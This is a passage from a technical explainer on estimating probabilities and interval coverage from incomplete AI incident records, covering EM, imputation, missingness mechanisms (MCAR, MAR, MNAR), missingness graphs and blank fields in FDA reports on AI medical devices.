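The matrix inversion also adds computing time. A severity table with 80 rows and five levels has 320 free probabilities, so the matrix for that table alone is 320 by 320. In a nine-variable network with half the values missing, Hougen and colleagues measured average run times of 0.25 seconds for EM-Fisher and 0.08 seconds for moment matching. Both times are trivial, but the gap between them was larger with nine variables than with three. They left a comparison with sampling methods for future work, so their experiments don't show how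 much time either approximation saves over data augmentation.

The regulator's 15 blank severities are also a problem here because they contribute no information about the regulator's severe share, so without a prior the matrix has no inverse. An analyst can at least see this failure, whereas EM alone would return its starting value without a warning. In larger networks, the matrix can be nearly impossible to invert for less obvious reasons. Hougen and colleagues list the number of complete records needed to prevent this as an open question.

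### Filling blanks once

A much simpler method is to fill in each blank with a best guess and then analyse the register as if it had been complete. This can go wrong in two ways.

The first is to fill every blank with its most probable value. A press record has a 40% chance of being severe and a company record a 10% chance, so "not severe" is the better guess for all 40 blanks. The completed register then has 12 severe records and 88 others. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(13, 89), which has a mean of 0.13 and a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.20. The interval excludes 0.22, the estimate that follows from the same probabilities. Each guess is reasonable by itself, but making all of them amounts to assuming that no severe incident has a blank severity.

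An analyst can avoid this bias by filling the blanks at each source's observed rate of severe incidents. This marks 8 of the 20 blank press records and 2 of the 20 blank company records as severe. The completed register then has 22 severe records out of 100, which agrees with EM. Its interval is still too narrow, because the 40 invented values count as observations.

Filling in the press row's 20 missing severities gives 16 severe records and 24 others, so the posterior becomes Beta(17, 25) instead of the correct Beta(9, 13). The 95% interval for θ₁ shrinks from 0.22–0.62 to about 0.26–0.55, but under the correct posterior, the probability that θ₁ lies in the narrower interval is only about 84%. Nearly half of the correct posterior's variance comes from not knowing the missing severities, and a single completed register leaves that part out.

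For the overall severe share of the 100 records, the treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment of the 40 blanks | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the records | 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| Exact posterior, or data augmentation | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| EM with Fisher information | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Fill once, in proportion | 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.31 |
| Fill once, with the likeliest value | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.20 |

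Filling in the blanks in proportion gives the second narrowest interval in the table, although the analyst has learned nothing new about any incident. With 400 blanks in the register, the interval would be even narrower.

Scutari gives the same warning about relying on the single most probable completion, because completed observations vary less than real ones by construction, which makes the results look more certain than they are. He also cites Oniśko and colleagues (2002), who found that simple ways of filling blanks can work well for estimating the probabilities in a sparse network. Both points can hold because a method can produce good estimates and bad intervals. Drawing each missing value at random would restore the natural variation among the records, but with only one set of draws the analyst would still be counting 40 guesses as data. The analyst has to repeat the draws and let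 the results differ, as in data augmentation.

The same error can arise when a language model assigns the missing severities. If the model finds details in the incident reports that establish the severity, its labels are new evidence and the interval should narrow. But if it mostly infers the severity from the kind of reporter or system, its 40 labels add little to the information already in the network, and counting them as 40 observations would make the interval too narrow.

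## How often do the computed intervals contain the true value?

An interval that is too narrow looks the same on the page as a correct one. The register can't reveal the difference, because nobody knows the true severe share of the incidents behind it. Statisticians therefore test a method on invented data, where they have chosen the truth themselves. For the network of reporter and severity, a test runs as follows:

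1. Draw "true" values of φ, θ₁ and θ₂, and work out the true overall severe share.
2. Generate 100 records from those values.
3. Blank some of the fields.
4. Run the method on the incomplete records to get a 95% interval for the severe share.
5. Note whether the interval contains the true share.

After 1,000 repetitions, the share of intervals that contain the true value is an estimate of the method's coverage. If only 880 do, its nominal 95% intervals have an estimated coverage of 88%.

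Hougen and colleagues check many confidence levels together. For each level γ, such as 0.5 or 0.95, they compare γ with the share of γ-intervals that contain the truth, and then average the differences:

gap = average over γ of | share of intervals containing the truth − γ |

A gap of zero means that intervals at every level contain the true value at their stated rate. The gap doesn't show whether intervals are too wide or too narrow. It also gives the 95% interval no more weight than the 30% interval, which people don't use.

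A method can pass the test without using the data. If the true shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an analyst who always reports 0.025 to 0.975 will be right exactly 95% of the time. Coverage is therefore informative only when read together with the width of the intervals.

Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximate posterior recalibration* that an exact posterior automatically passes a coverage test when the true values are drawn from the analyst's own prior. For example, among all simulated press rows with 8 severe records out of 20, the true values follow the posterior Beta(9, 13) by Bayes' rule, so 95% of them lie in its 95% interval. The same holds for every other possible set of records, and so for the average over all of them. It holds however many fields are blank, provided the blanks are unrelated to the missing values. Having less data makes the exact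 interval wider but doesn't make it miss the true value more often. A gap between the nominal 95% and the measured coverage in such a test therefore comes from approximating the posterior.

### Values hidden at random

In their first experiment, Hougen and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks and 120 records from each. Every variable had three possible values. They kept between 10% and 90% of the entries and hid the rest by a rule unrelated to their content. For the nine-variable network, the gaps were:

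| Method | 10% of values kept | 90% of values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | 0.0635 | 0.0017 |
| EM-Fisher | 0.0487 | 0.0036 |
| Gaussian approximation | 0.0538 | 0.0476 |

With 10% of the values, moment matching was off by about six percentage points on average. With 90%, moment matching and EM-Fisher were both off by less than half a percentage point, and the difference between them is too small to matter in practice.

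The 10% condition leaves very little direct evidence about how a variable and its parent are related. If each value has an independent 10% chance of surviving, both appear together in only 1% of records, or about one of the 120 records. At 90%, they appear together in about 97. When few values survive, most of the information comes from ambiguous records, which the approximations handle imperfectly.

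The Gaussian approximation barely improved. Its gap fell to 0.0331 with 40% of the values kept, then rose again with more data. The gap doesn't distinguish intervals that are too wide from those that are too narrow, so it may have dipped because the intervals went from too wide to too narrow.

The likely reason for the remaining gap is the symmetric shape of the normal distribution, which also fitted the company row poorly. For a single row with a uniform prior and no blanks, Heckerman's version of the approximation gives the textbook interval for a proportion p̂ from n records:

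p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook 95% interval on simulated AI benchmark results. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and generated 200 datasets from each, at each of four sizes. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point. Intervals from the Beta posterior came close to their stated coverage on the same data.

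These datasets had no blanks, so missing data cannot explain the shortfall. The 120 records in the network experiment are also spread across many table rows. A variable with one three-valued parent has three rows, with about 40 records each on average and fewer in the rare ones. Restoring hidden values doesn't add records, so some rows still have too few for a normal distribution to fit. *Second-Order Learning and Inference using Incomplete Data for Uncertain Bayesian Networks*, an earlier two-variable study by Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, reduces this problem by fitting a Beta distribution to the mean and variance before reading off an interval.

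### Outcomes recorded, causes hidden

The second experiment hid values in a pattern. Hougen and colleagues gave each method 20 complete records and then 100 records that showed only the leaf variables, which have no arrows leading out of them. Moment matching now produced intervals that were too narrow, because it ignores the dependence between table rows. Hougen and colleagues plot this result but don't give numbers for the size of the error.

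An incident register has the same pattern if reporters can see the harm but only an investigation can establish the cause. Suppose software flaws cause half of all incidents, and 80% of those incidents are severe, compared with 20% of the others. Flaws then cause 80% of severe incidents. Investigators document 20 incidents in full, and another 100 records give the severity but not the cause.

The 100 extra records give a much better estimate of the overall severe share, but they can't show whether that share is high because flaws are common or because flaws usually do severe harm. The estimates of how common flaws are and how often they do severe harm therefore have a negative covariance, as the two severity rows did after record 101.

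The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.126 for the share of severe incidents due to flaws, both after the 20 complete records and after the other 100 are added. An analyst who uses the smaller variance of each table entry but drops the covariances would get 0.108, and the resulting "95%" interval would contain the true share only about 90% of the time.

Kaplan and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of outcome-only records would not reduce this uncertainty. The reason is easier to see if the network's arrow is reversed to run from severity to cause. A record without a cause then lacks the child variable, and the unknown probability cancels as it did for blank severities. Ten investigated severe incidents, six of them due to flaws, give a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.83 under a uniform prior. A million further press reports that never mention a cause should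 not narrow that interval. If an analyst's software narrows it after adding such reports, the software is probably ignoring a dependence.

Kaplan and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 complete records and 100 that showed only the outcome. Intervals from EM with the full Fisher covariance contained the true value about as often as stated, but setting the covariances to zero made them too narrow. When the extra records showed only the cause, the covariances were already zero, so this step did not change the intervals.

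Ignoring dependence can make intervals wider as well as narrower. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) compares ways of carrying uncertainty through a calculation. One method treated intermediate results as independent when they were not. With 100 observations for each probability, it predicted a typical error of 0.071, about twice the actual 0.035.

Simulation can also help correct such errors. Cai and colleagues widen an approximate posterior by whatever factor brings its simulated coverage up to the stated level. When they deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow, their method gave a factor of 3.1 for the 95% interval, and coverage rose to 95.2%. How well the factor works on real data depends on how accurate the model and prior used in the simulation are.

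### Coverage at one true rate

All of these tests average over many sets of true probabilities, so the results depend on how the experimenters chose them. Hougen and colleagues say only that their networks were randomly generated and don't state the distribution. They may have drawn the true probabilities from the prior, as related work does. *SOLBP* (2022), a companion paper by three of the same authors, draws each row of its true probability tables from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which is also its prior for learning. Kaplan and colleagues also draw their true probabilities from the prior. If Hougen and colleagues did the same, they tested the methods under conditions that guarantee an exact posterior's intervals will contain the true value at the stated rate, on average.

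For a single proportion, *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that Bayesian intervals have exactly the stated coverage on average over the prior, but only approximately that coverage at a fixed value. A regulator has one chatbot with one true failure rate, so average coverage doesn't guarantee the stated coverage at that rate.

The approximation can be very bad. For a row with 20 filled records and a uniform prior, an analyst can calculate the coverage of the 95% interval exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains the truth:

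| True probability of severe harm | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 82% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The last row is zero because even when none of the 20 records is severe, the interval starts at 0.0012, so it always misses a true probability of 0.001. Coverage averaged over the prior is still exactly 95%, since a uniform prior gives only about 0.1% of its weight to probabilities that small. Rare catastrophic harms have probabilities in this range. A one-sided upper bound avoids the problem because it has no lower limit.

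Choosing a prior with a small mean can cause the opposite error. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) gives an example in which the true rate and the prior mean are both 0.001, yet coverage is only around 10%. A Beta prior with such a small mean can put most of its probability extremely close to zero. Beta(0.001, 0.999), for example, has the right mean and the weight of one imaginary record. After 100 records without an event, its 95% interval ends far below one in a billion. With 100 records, the interval contains the true rate only if exactly one event occurs, which happens about 9% of the time. Coverage is high with the paper's remedy, a prior whose density peaks near the expected rate.

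Near the centre of the prior, coverage tends to be too high. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that a test using a single true value from the centre can be expected to show this excess coverage, so it would make a method look safer than it is. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025), using a bell-shaped prior on the log-odds scale, also finds that coverage varies with the true proportion's distance from the prior value of 0.5, as well as with the proportion itself and the sample size. When the true proportion is close to 0.5, smaller samples have higher coverage because the prior pulls the estimate toward 0.5, which is nearly correct.

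Bowyer and colleagues also tested cases where the true accuracies didn't match the prior. When they drew accuracies clustered around 0.83 but used a uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though the effect faded quickly as the datasets grew. They found much the same at fixed accuracies of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. These results are encouraging for ordinary benchmarks, but an accuracy of 0.95 means a failure rate of one in twenty, far above the rates that matter for catastrophic harm.

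Cai and colleagues show that even an exact calculation looks wrong when an analyst draws the true values from the posterior to keep them close to what the data suggest. In their example, the correct posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Adjusting it to pass the test would move the mean to 0.75 and cut the standard deviation to 0.61, making the posterior overconfident. For a particular rate of concern, such as one in a thousand, the analyst would do better to fix the true value at that rate and report the coverage there.

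### Wrong models and informative blanks

Hougen and colleagues gave every method the correct network structure. An incident analyst has to choose its arrows, and a missing one can bias the estimate. For instance, without the arrow from reporter to severity, the analyst could not use the register's blank records to correct the raw severe share of 0.20.

Their simulated records were also independent of one another, unlike several reports about the same product. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar problem with benchmark questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. On small datasets, intervals that ignored the groups contained the true value less often than they should have. A Bayesian model that included the variation between groups came close to its stated coverage, even when the true accuracies didn't match its prior. An analyst could use such a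 model only if a register reliably linked related records.

The most important limitation for incident data is that values were hidden regardless of what they were. Ramoni and Sebastiani (1997), in *Learning Bayesian Networks from Incomplete Databases*, report that their estimation method is more robust than Gibbs sampling when the assumed pattern of missing data is wrong. That finding is about point estimates. Even when a wrong assumption changes an estimate only a little, the interval around it can still be much too narrow.

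Coverage falls sharply if step 3 of the simulation makes severe incidents more likely to have a blank severity field. Suppose 40% of press incidents are severe, and the field is blank for three quarters of the severe ones and a third of the others. Half of the fields are then blank, as in the register, but only 20% of the filled ones are marked "severe". With 20 filled records, the 95% interval contains the true 40% only 59% of the time, compared with 96% when the blanks are unrelated to severity. With 200, it almost never does, because the interval narrows around the recorded share of 20%.

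## When can the reason for a blank be ignored?

The interval failed in that last simulation because the chance of a blank severity field depended on the severity. All the earlier calculations left the reason for the blanks out of the model. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore that reason.

### Three kinds of missingness

Let y be the full contents of the register, including the values that are missing, and let m be the missingness pattern, the list of blank fields. A missingness model gives the probability g(m | y, ψ) of each pattern for each possible y, where ψ denotes the model's unknown parameters, such as the chance that a press record has a blank severity.

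Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if g(m | y, ψ) is the same for every y. This would be true if a faulty software update wiped the severity from 40 records regardless of what they contained.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if g(m | y, ψ) is the same for every y that agrees with the observed fields, so that, given those fields, the probability of the blanks doesn't depend on the missing values. For example, the press might omit the severity from half of its records and companies from a third of theirs, regardless of how severe the incident was. The calculations with the reporter field relied on MAR.

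Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability of the pattern of blanks depends on the missing values even when the observed values stay fixed. A company whose lawyers withhold the details of its worst incidents would produce such blanks.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that statisticians had been using two versions of MAR. Rubin's version concerns only the pattern of blanks that occurred, while the stronger version, "everywhere MAR", concerns every pattern that could have occurred. A register that happened to have no blanks would automatically meet Rubin's version, but it would fail the stronger one if severe incidents had been more likely to end up with a blank. Rubin's version is enough for computing a posterior, but a claim about coverage needs everywhere MAR, because coverage depends on all the registers that might have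 arisen.

### Why the missingness model drops out

The analyst sees the filled fields, y_obs, and the pattern of blanks, m. Their joint probability is a sum over every way of completing the register:

p(y_obs, m | θ, ψ) = Σ p(y | θ) × g(m | y, ψ)

Under MAR, g has the same value for every completion, so it can move outside the sum. The remaining sum is the probability of the filled fields:

p(y_obs, m | θ, ψ) = g(m | y_obs, ψ) × p(y_obs | θ)

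If the priors on θ and ψ are independent, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ, ψ | y_obs, m) ∝ [p(θ) × p(y_obs | θ)] × [p(ψ) × g(m | y_obs, ψ)]

The second bracket doesn't contain θ, so averaging over ψ leaves the shape of the posterior for θ unchanged. An analyst who didn't model the missingness would get the same posterior, so statisticians call such missingness ignorable.

The press records show how this works. Let β be the chance that a press record has a blank severity. The probability of 8 severe records, 12 others and 20 blanks is proportional to

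θ₁⁸ (1 − θ₁)¹² × β²⁰ (1 − β)²⁰

The first two terms give the posterior Beta(9, 13) for any value of β.

The independence of the priors matters too. Suppose the analyst believed that newsrooms facing many severe incidents leave more fields blank, and even assumed that β equals θ₁. The blanks would still be MAR, because newsrooms would be equally likely to leave the field blank in severe and other records. But the 20 blanks would be evidence about θ₁, and the posterior would become Beta(29, 33), with a mean of 0.47 instead of 0.41. Ignoring the blanks would then waste information, though it wouldn't bias the estimate.

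MAR is sufficient for ignorability, and for many models it is also necessary. Lu and Copas prove the necessity in *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* (2004) for models that meet a technical condition called completeness. For example, with a single severe share θ, the probability of a blank is θ times the chance of a blank for a severe incident, plus 1 − θ times the chance for any other incident. Unless those two chances are equal, the number of blanks carries information about θ, and an analyst who ignores it uses the wrong likelihood.

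As Seaman and colleagues stress, ignorability in Rubin's sense is a property of the missingness model the analyst assumes. The analyst can't use the algebra to check whether the real process fits that model.

### The register when severe incidents are harder to record

Suppose that 40 of the 100 incidents were severe, and that the severity field is filled in for 30% of the severe incidents and 80% of the others. The expected counts are:

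| True severity | Incidents | Severity filled in | Severity blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Not severe | 60 | 48 | 12 |

The analyst sees 12 severe records, 48 others and 40 blanks, the same register we have been using. Dropping the blanks therefore gives the same interval, 0.12 to 0.32, which excludes the true share of 0.40.

More records would make the problem worse, because the interval would narrow around the same wrong value. With ten times as many, the analyst would see 120 severe records and 480 others, and the interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.23.

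Adjusting for the reporter doesn't fix this. If 25 of the 40 press incidents and 15 of the 60 company incidents were severe, much the same recording habits would produce the earlier counts by reporter. Severity would be filled in for 8 of the 25 severe press incidents, 4 of the 15 severe company incidents, and 80% of the other incidents in each group. The analyst's adjusted interval is 0.14 to 0.35, which also excludes 0.40.

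Someone who knew the two recording rates could recover the original counts by division, since 12/0.3 = 40 and 48/0.8 = 60. But the register doesn't contain those rates. If 20 incidents had been severe and the field had been filled in for 60% of incidents regardless of severity, the expected counts would also be 12, 48 and 40.

### Missingness graphs

Mohan and Pearl (2019), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, represent the reasons for blanks by adding a recording node to the network for each field that can be blank. The node shows whether the field's value was recorded, and whatever influences the recording has an arrow into it. In an MCAR graph, no data variable has an arrow into a recording node. In an MAR graph, such arrows come only from fields that are never blank, and no hidden cause links the recording nodes to the data. An arrow from severity to "severity recorded"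 makes the graph MNAR.

Two variables in the graph are independent, given a set of known variables, if every path between them is blocked. A known variable in the middle of a path blocks it, unless that variable is a collider, meaning that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider blocks the path when it and all its effects are unknown, and knowing any of them opens the path.

Näf, Scornet and Josse (2024) explain in *What is a good imputation under MAR missingness?* that the graphical definition of MAR is stricter than Rubin's. Suppose a register loses some severities by accident. Investigators look for an incident's cause only if its severity is on file, and they do so more often for severe incidents. Severity is sometimes missing and affects whether the cause is recorded, so the data are MNAR under the graphical definition. But severity affects the search for a cause only in records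 where the analyst can see it, so Rubin's condition still holds and the ordinary posterior is valid.

The main use of a missingness graph is to determine whether a quantity is recoverable. Tian (2016), in *Recoverability of Joint Distribution from Missing Data*, gives the definition: a quantity is recoverable if any two models that fit the graph, and that imply the same distribution of observed data, also agree on that quantity. For an MAR graph in which the reporter alone influences recording, the severe share is recoverable as

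P(severe) = Σ P(reporter) × P(severe | reporter, severity recorded)

For the register, this formula gives 0.22 in one step, the estimate that EM reached by iteration.

Van den Broeck, Mohan and colleagues built such closed-form estimators for whole networks in *Efficient Algorithms for Bayesian Network Parameter Learning from Incomplete Data* (2014). On simulated MAR data from a network of 37 variables, with a limit of ten minutes, EM with ten random starts could not handle more than 1,000 records. A single EM run reached 10,000, and the closed-form methods handled datasets a hundred times larger. This speed matters less for incident data, because the AI Incident Database has only about 1,000 records. At that size, in a companion test on the same network with MCAR data, EM was closer to the true probabilities. The formulas also give only point estimates, so an interval takes further work.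 They are useful to an incident analyst because the same approach extends to some MNAR data, where EM is generally biased.

### Two fields that affect each other's recording

Suppose each record has fields for severity and cause, and either can be blank. Engineers who find a software flaw tend to write up the flaw and leave out the harm, so the cause affects whether the severity is recorded. Companies investigate severe incidents under legal privilege, so the severity affects whether the cause is recorded. Neither field's value affects whether that field is recorded, and recording one field doesn't affect whether the other is recorded. The data are missing not at random (MNAR), because whether each field is recorded depends on a value that may be missing.

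Write s for the severity, c for the cause, R₁ for "severity recorded" and R₂ for "cause recorded". The probability of a complete record is

P(s, c, R₁, R₂) = P(s, c) × P(R₁ | c) × P(R₂ | s)

The factor P(R₁ | c) looks impossible to estimate, because the cause is sometimes blank. But once the cause is known, whether it was recorded tells us nothing more about R₁. We can therefore estimate the factor from the records that do state a cause, as P(R₁ | c, R₂). By the same argument, P(R₂ | s) equals P(R₂ | s, R₁). Dividing gives

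P(s, c) = P(s, c, R₁, R₂) / [P(R₁ | c, R₂) × P(R₂ | s, R₁)]

Everything on the right is observable. *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (2026) describes this recovery as weighting each complete record by one over its chance of being complete.

Take an invented register of 1,000 incidents, of which 460 have both fields filled in. Among the records that state a cause, the severity is present in 132 of 330 with a software flaw (0.4) and in 328 of 410 with another cause (0.8). Among those that state a severity, the cause is present in 100 of 200 severe records (0.5) and 360 of 400 others (0.9). The weights then work out as follows:

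| Severity and cause | Complete records | Chance of being complete | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, software flaw | 60 | 0.4 × 0.5 | 300 |
| Severe, other cause | 40 | 0.8 × 0.5 | 100 |
| Not severe, software flaw | 72 | 0.4 × 0.9 | 200 |
| Not severe, other cause | 288 | 0.8 × 0.9 | 400 |

The estimated severe share is 400 out of 1,000, or 0.40, which is the true value in this example. The complete records alone give 100/460, or 0.22. EM, which treats the blanks as ignorable, would converge to about 0.38. That is much closer, but the error would not shrink with more data.

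Mohan and Pearl give a rule for graphs with no arrows between recording nodes. The full distribution is recoverable if and only if no field is linked to its own recording node, either directly or by a path on which every intermediate variable is a collider. *Recursive Equations For Imputation Of Missing Not At Random Data* (2025) cites a similar rule by Nabi and colleagues for recovering the data and the missingness process together, which holds if every combination of values and blanks has a positive probability. These results depend on having the right graph, and Van den Broeck and colleagues warn that the formulas for MNAR data are extremely sensitive to its structure.

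### A field that affects its own recording

Recovery fails for the 100-record register, whose graph has an arrow from severity to "severity recorded". A severe share of 0.40 fits this graph if severity is recorded for 30% of severe incidents and 80% of the others. A share of 0.20 also fits if severity is recorded for 60% of both groups. The two models imply the same observed data but have different severe shares, so by Tian's definition the share is not recoverable, even from an infinite number of records.

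How often this happens is debatable. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026) argues that in many real situations a value has no effect on its own recording once other relevant variables are taken into account. Incident records could work this way if severe harm led to blanks only by provoking lawsuits and every record stated whether there was a lawsuit. The severities would then be MAR given that field. However, *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* (2025) lists income surveys and sensitive health questions as common cases where values do affect their own recording. A company deciding what to disclose about its own failures seems closer to those cases, since it can withhold a damaging detail before anyone sues.

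A second variable can sometimes rescue the estimate. Mohan and Pearl show this for a two-valued field that affects its own recording, given another field that is never blank and depends on the first. Suppose every record in the register states whether there was an official inquiry. There was one in 9 of the 12 records marked severe (75%), 12 of the 48 marked not severe (25%), and 45 of all 100. If inquiries have no effect on recording among incidents of the same severity, those percentages also apply to the blank records, and the severe share θ must satisfy

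0.75 × θ + 0.25 × (1 − θ) = 0.45

The solution is θ = 0.40, the true share, but the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.10, twice what 100 filled severities would give. The assumption is also hard to meet, because an inquiry would often publish the severity and so fill in the blank.

### Which assumptions can data refute?

MCAR is the easiest to refute, because it implies that blanks are equally common in every group of records. In the register, severity is blank in 50% of press records and 33% of company records. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence against MCAR. The same percentages in 1,000 records would rule it out.

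MAR is harder to test. If only severity has blanks, no data can refute MAR, because the test would need the missing values. Mohan and Pearl prove that the graphical version of MAR becomes testable once at least two fields can be blank. In the register of 1,000, among records that state a severity, 50% of severe incidents and 90% of others also state a cause. Under the graphical version, these rates should be equal among records that match on every field without blanks. Every field in this register has blanks, so the rates should be equal with no matching, and the difference refutes that version.

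The ordinary posterior can still be valid when a register fails the test. The register whose investigators searched for causes more often after severe incidents would also fail, even though it meets Rubin's weaker condition. Passing the test doesn't prove the posterior valid either, because the test can't compare recorded severities with missing ones.

Some MNAR models are testable too. If each field affects whether the other is recorded, as assumed, the weighted records must add up to the size of the register. Here they do, since 300 + 100 + 200 + 400 = 1,000. With 80 more records blank in both fields, the register would have held 1,080 but the weighted total would still have been 1,000, giving the analyst reason to doubt the graph. The *Response to Discussions* conjectures that MNAR models with recoverable data generally have testable implications of some kind.

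None of these tests can rule out that severity directly affects whether it is recorded. Mohan and Pearl also give two graphs that no data can tell apart, although the joint distribution is recoverable in only one of them. They conclude that no algorithm can decide from the data alone whether a quantity is recoverable. The analyst has to learn something about how the records were filled in, for instance from the database's editors or the companies that report to it.

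### Does it help to add more fields?

Because MAR is hard to check, some statisticians advise adding every available variable to the model, hoping the observed fields will then account for the blanks. Adding the reporter field works if the blanks depend on the reporter and on nothing else related to severity. Adding the lawsuit field would help for the same reason.

But an added field can also break an assumption that held without it. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when the added field is a collider between the missing value and its recording. Suppose an incident gets long press coverage exactly when it happened in a busy place or the company talked openly about it. Half of all incidents happen in busy places, where 60% are severe, compared with 20% elsewhere. Independently of place, half involve open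 companies, which disclose the severity 90% of the time, compared with 30% for secretive ones. The register records long coverage but not the place or the company's openness.

If the analyst leaves coverage out, the estimate is correct because severity and recording are unrelated. Of the filled records, 40% are severe, the same as the true share. Adjusting for coverage creates a link between severity and recording. Among incidents with long coverage, those involving secretive companies must have happened in busy places, so they are more often severe. They are also more often blank, and the estimate falls to 37%.

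Mathur and colleagues found a real case in a Stockholm health survey, which they used to study changes in people's reported sexual identity. Adding income, which was available for over 99% of participants and seemed a natural choice, consistently pulled the estimated effects toward zero. They had predicted this from their graph because they judged that stigma affected both income and identity, and that parental leave affected both income and response to the follow-up. Neither stigma nor parental leave was measured.

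They also prove that, apart from some special cases, if any set of added fields makes MAR hold, then so does the set of all blank-free fields that causally affect the data of interest or whether they are recorded. An analyst can choose this set without knowing the whole causal graph. The reporter belongs in it if reporters differ in how often they state the severity. Long coverage doesn't belong, because it is only a consequence of other things. Fields with blanks of their own generally can't restore MAR, which leaves few candidates in a register where most fields can be blank.

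Each added field also divides the records into smaller groups, and every group needs some filled severities. Näf and colleagues point out that MAR doesn't guarantee that each group has any. The regulator's 15 records, all without a severity, could be MAR and still give no information about the regulator's severe share.

If no available set of fields makes MAR hold, including a field that affects only whether a value is recorded can increase the bias. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a second analysis that uses only the fields believed to affect the data of interest. A large difference between the two estimates suggests bias. Agreement is weaker evidence that bias is absent, because both estimates can be wrong in the same direction if severity affects whether it is recorded.

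## Are blank fields in AI incident records missing at random?

Whether a real register's data are missing at random (MAR) depends on how people filled in its records. A difference in the share of blank fields between observed groups, as with the press and company records, is evidence only against the data being missing completely at random (MCAR). Evidence that data are missing not at random (MNAR) must come from recovered values or from knowledge of the recording process.

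Whether blank fields are missing at random depends on why they were left blank, not on how many there are. If a company left severities blank because someone died, they would be MNAR even if only 5% of the register's severities were blank. A register with 90% of its severities blank could still be MCAR.

### Reports on AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. They counted a field as missing if it was empty or contained "No information":

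| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Event location | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Event date | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the paper's counts for that field, 509 empty and 101 with "No information", add up to 65% of the reports. Both figures are far above 43%.

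These gaps are evidence against MCAR for the device database as a whole. They are weaker evidence about AI devices as a class, because 594 of the 943 reports concern just two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and DarioHealth's home blood glucose meter. How those two manufacturers fill in reports could explain much of the difference. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, searched several regulators' databases and likewise found that the detail varied by device, manufacturer and regulator. An analyst can see all three, so the variation is compatible with MAR.

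Some blanks follow from the FDA's rules. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, voluntary reports have no data in the sections that hold the event location and the health-professional field. These fields are blank whatever their values would have been, so the values are missing at random given the type of report. But this rule probably explains few of the blanks in the AI sample, because all 943 reports have an event type, which the FDA lists as relevant only to manufacturers' reports.

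In a manufacturer's report, the event location goes in Section F, which is for information from a hospital, importer or distributor. An undated trade report, The Gray Sheet's *Manufacturer omission of MDR user facility data is common deficiency, FDA says*, describes many manufacturers leaving the section empty whenever the hospital or distributor had done so. The location is MAR only if, among reports that match on the product and the other filled fields, it doesn't affect whether anyone records it. This may not hold. When a device fails in a patient's home, there may be no hospital to supply the information, so the location could be blank because the event happened at home. This mechanism would make the blanks MNAR for a device used both at home and in hospital, though not for one used only at home, since its location can be inferred from the product name.

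Manufacturers' accounts of failed follow-up explain some of the other gaps. In a report that lacked the location and information about the reporter, DarioHealth wrote that the user "refused to troubleshoot with Dario's representatives". Another report with large gaps describes several unanswered attempts to reach the user. If these accounts are accurate, some fields are blank because people didn't answer, rather than because of a clerical accident.

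The reports that Babic and colleagues quote don't show whether the people who didn't answer differed from those who did. If patients are harder to reach than nurses, the health-professional field is missing not at random (MNAR), because it is blank more often when the true answer is "no". Missing details about harm could be biased in either direction. A user with a trivial problem may not bother to reply, while one who was badly hurt may be unable to, or may have a lawyer who advises against it.

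### A field that is missing from every record

The event location is blank in every AI-device report. Suppose an analyst sorts locations into home, hospital, clinic and elsewhere, and starts with a uniform Dirichlet prior, which has a parameter of 1 for each category. Like a blank severity, a blank location leaves the distribution unchanged, so after 943 such reports the posterior is still the prior, and the 95% interval for the share of events at home still runs from 0.01 to 0.71.

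The data could even be missing completely at random (MCAR), if manufacturers always left the location blank, wherever the failure happened. The reports would still give no information about location, just as the regulator's 15 records without a severity give none about severity. They also couldn't show whether failures at home do more harm than failures in hospital, since that comparison needs both the location and the harm.

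About 10% of reports on devices in general give a location. Using them to fill in the missing locations would mean assuming that AI devices fail in the same places as other devices, which the 943 reports can't test. For some devices, the product name is a better guide, but using it relies on outside knowledge of where people use the product.

### Entries that are filled in but wrong

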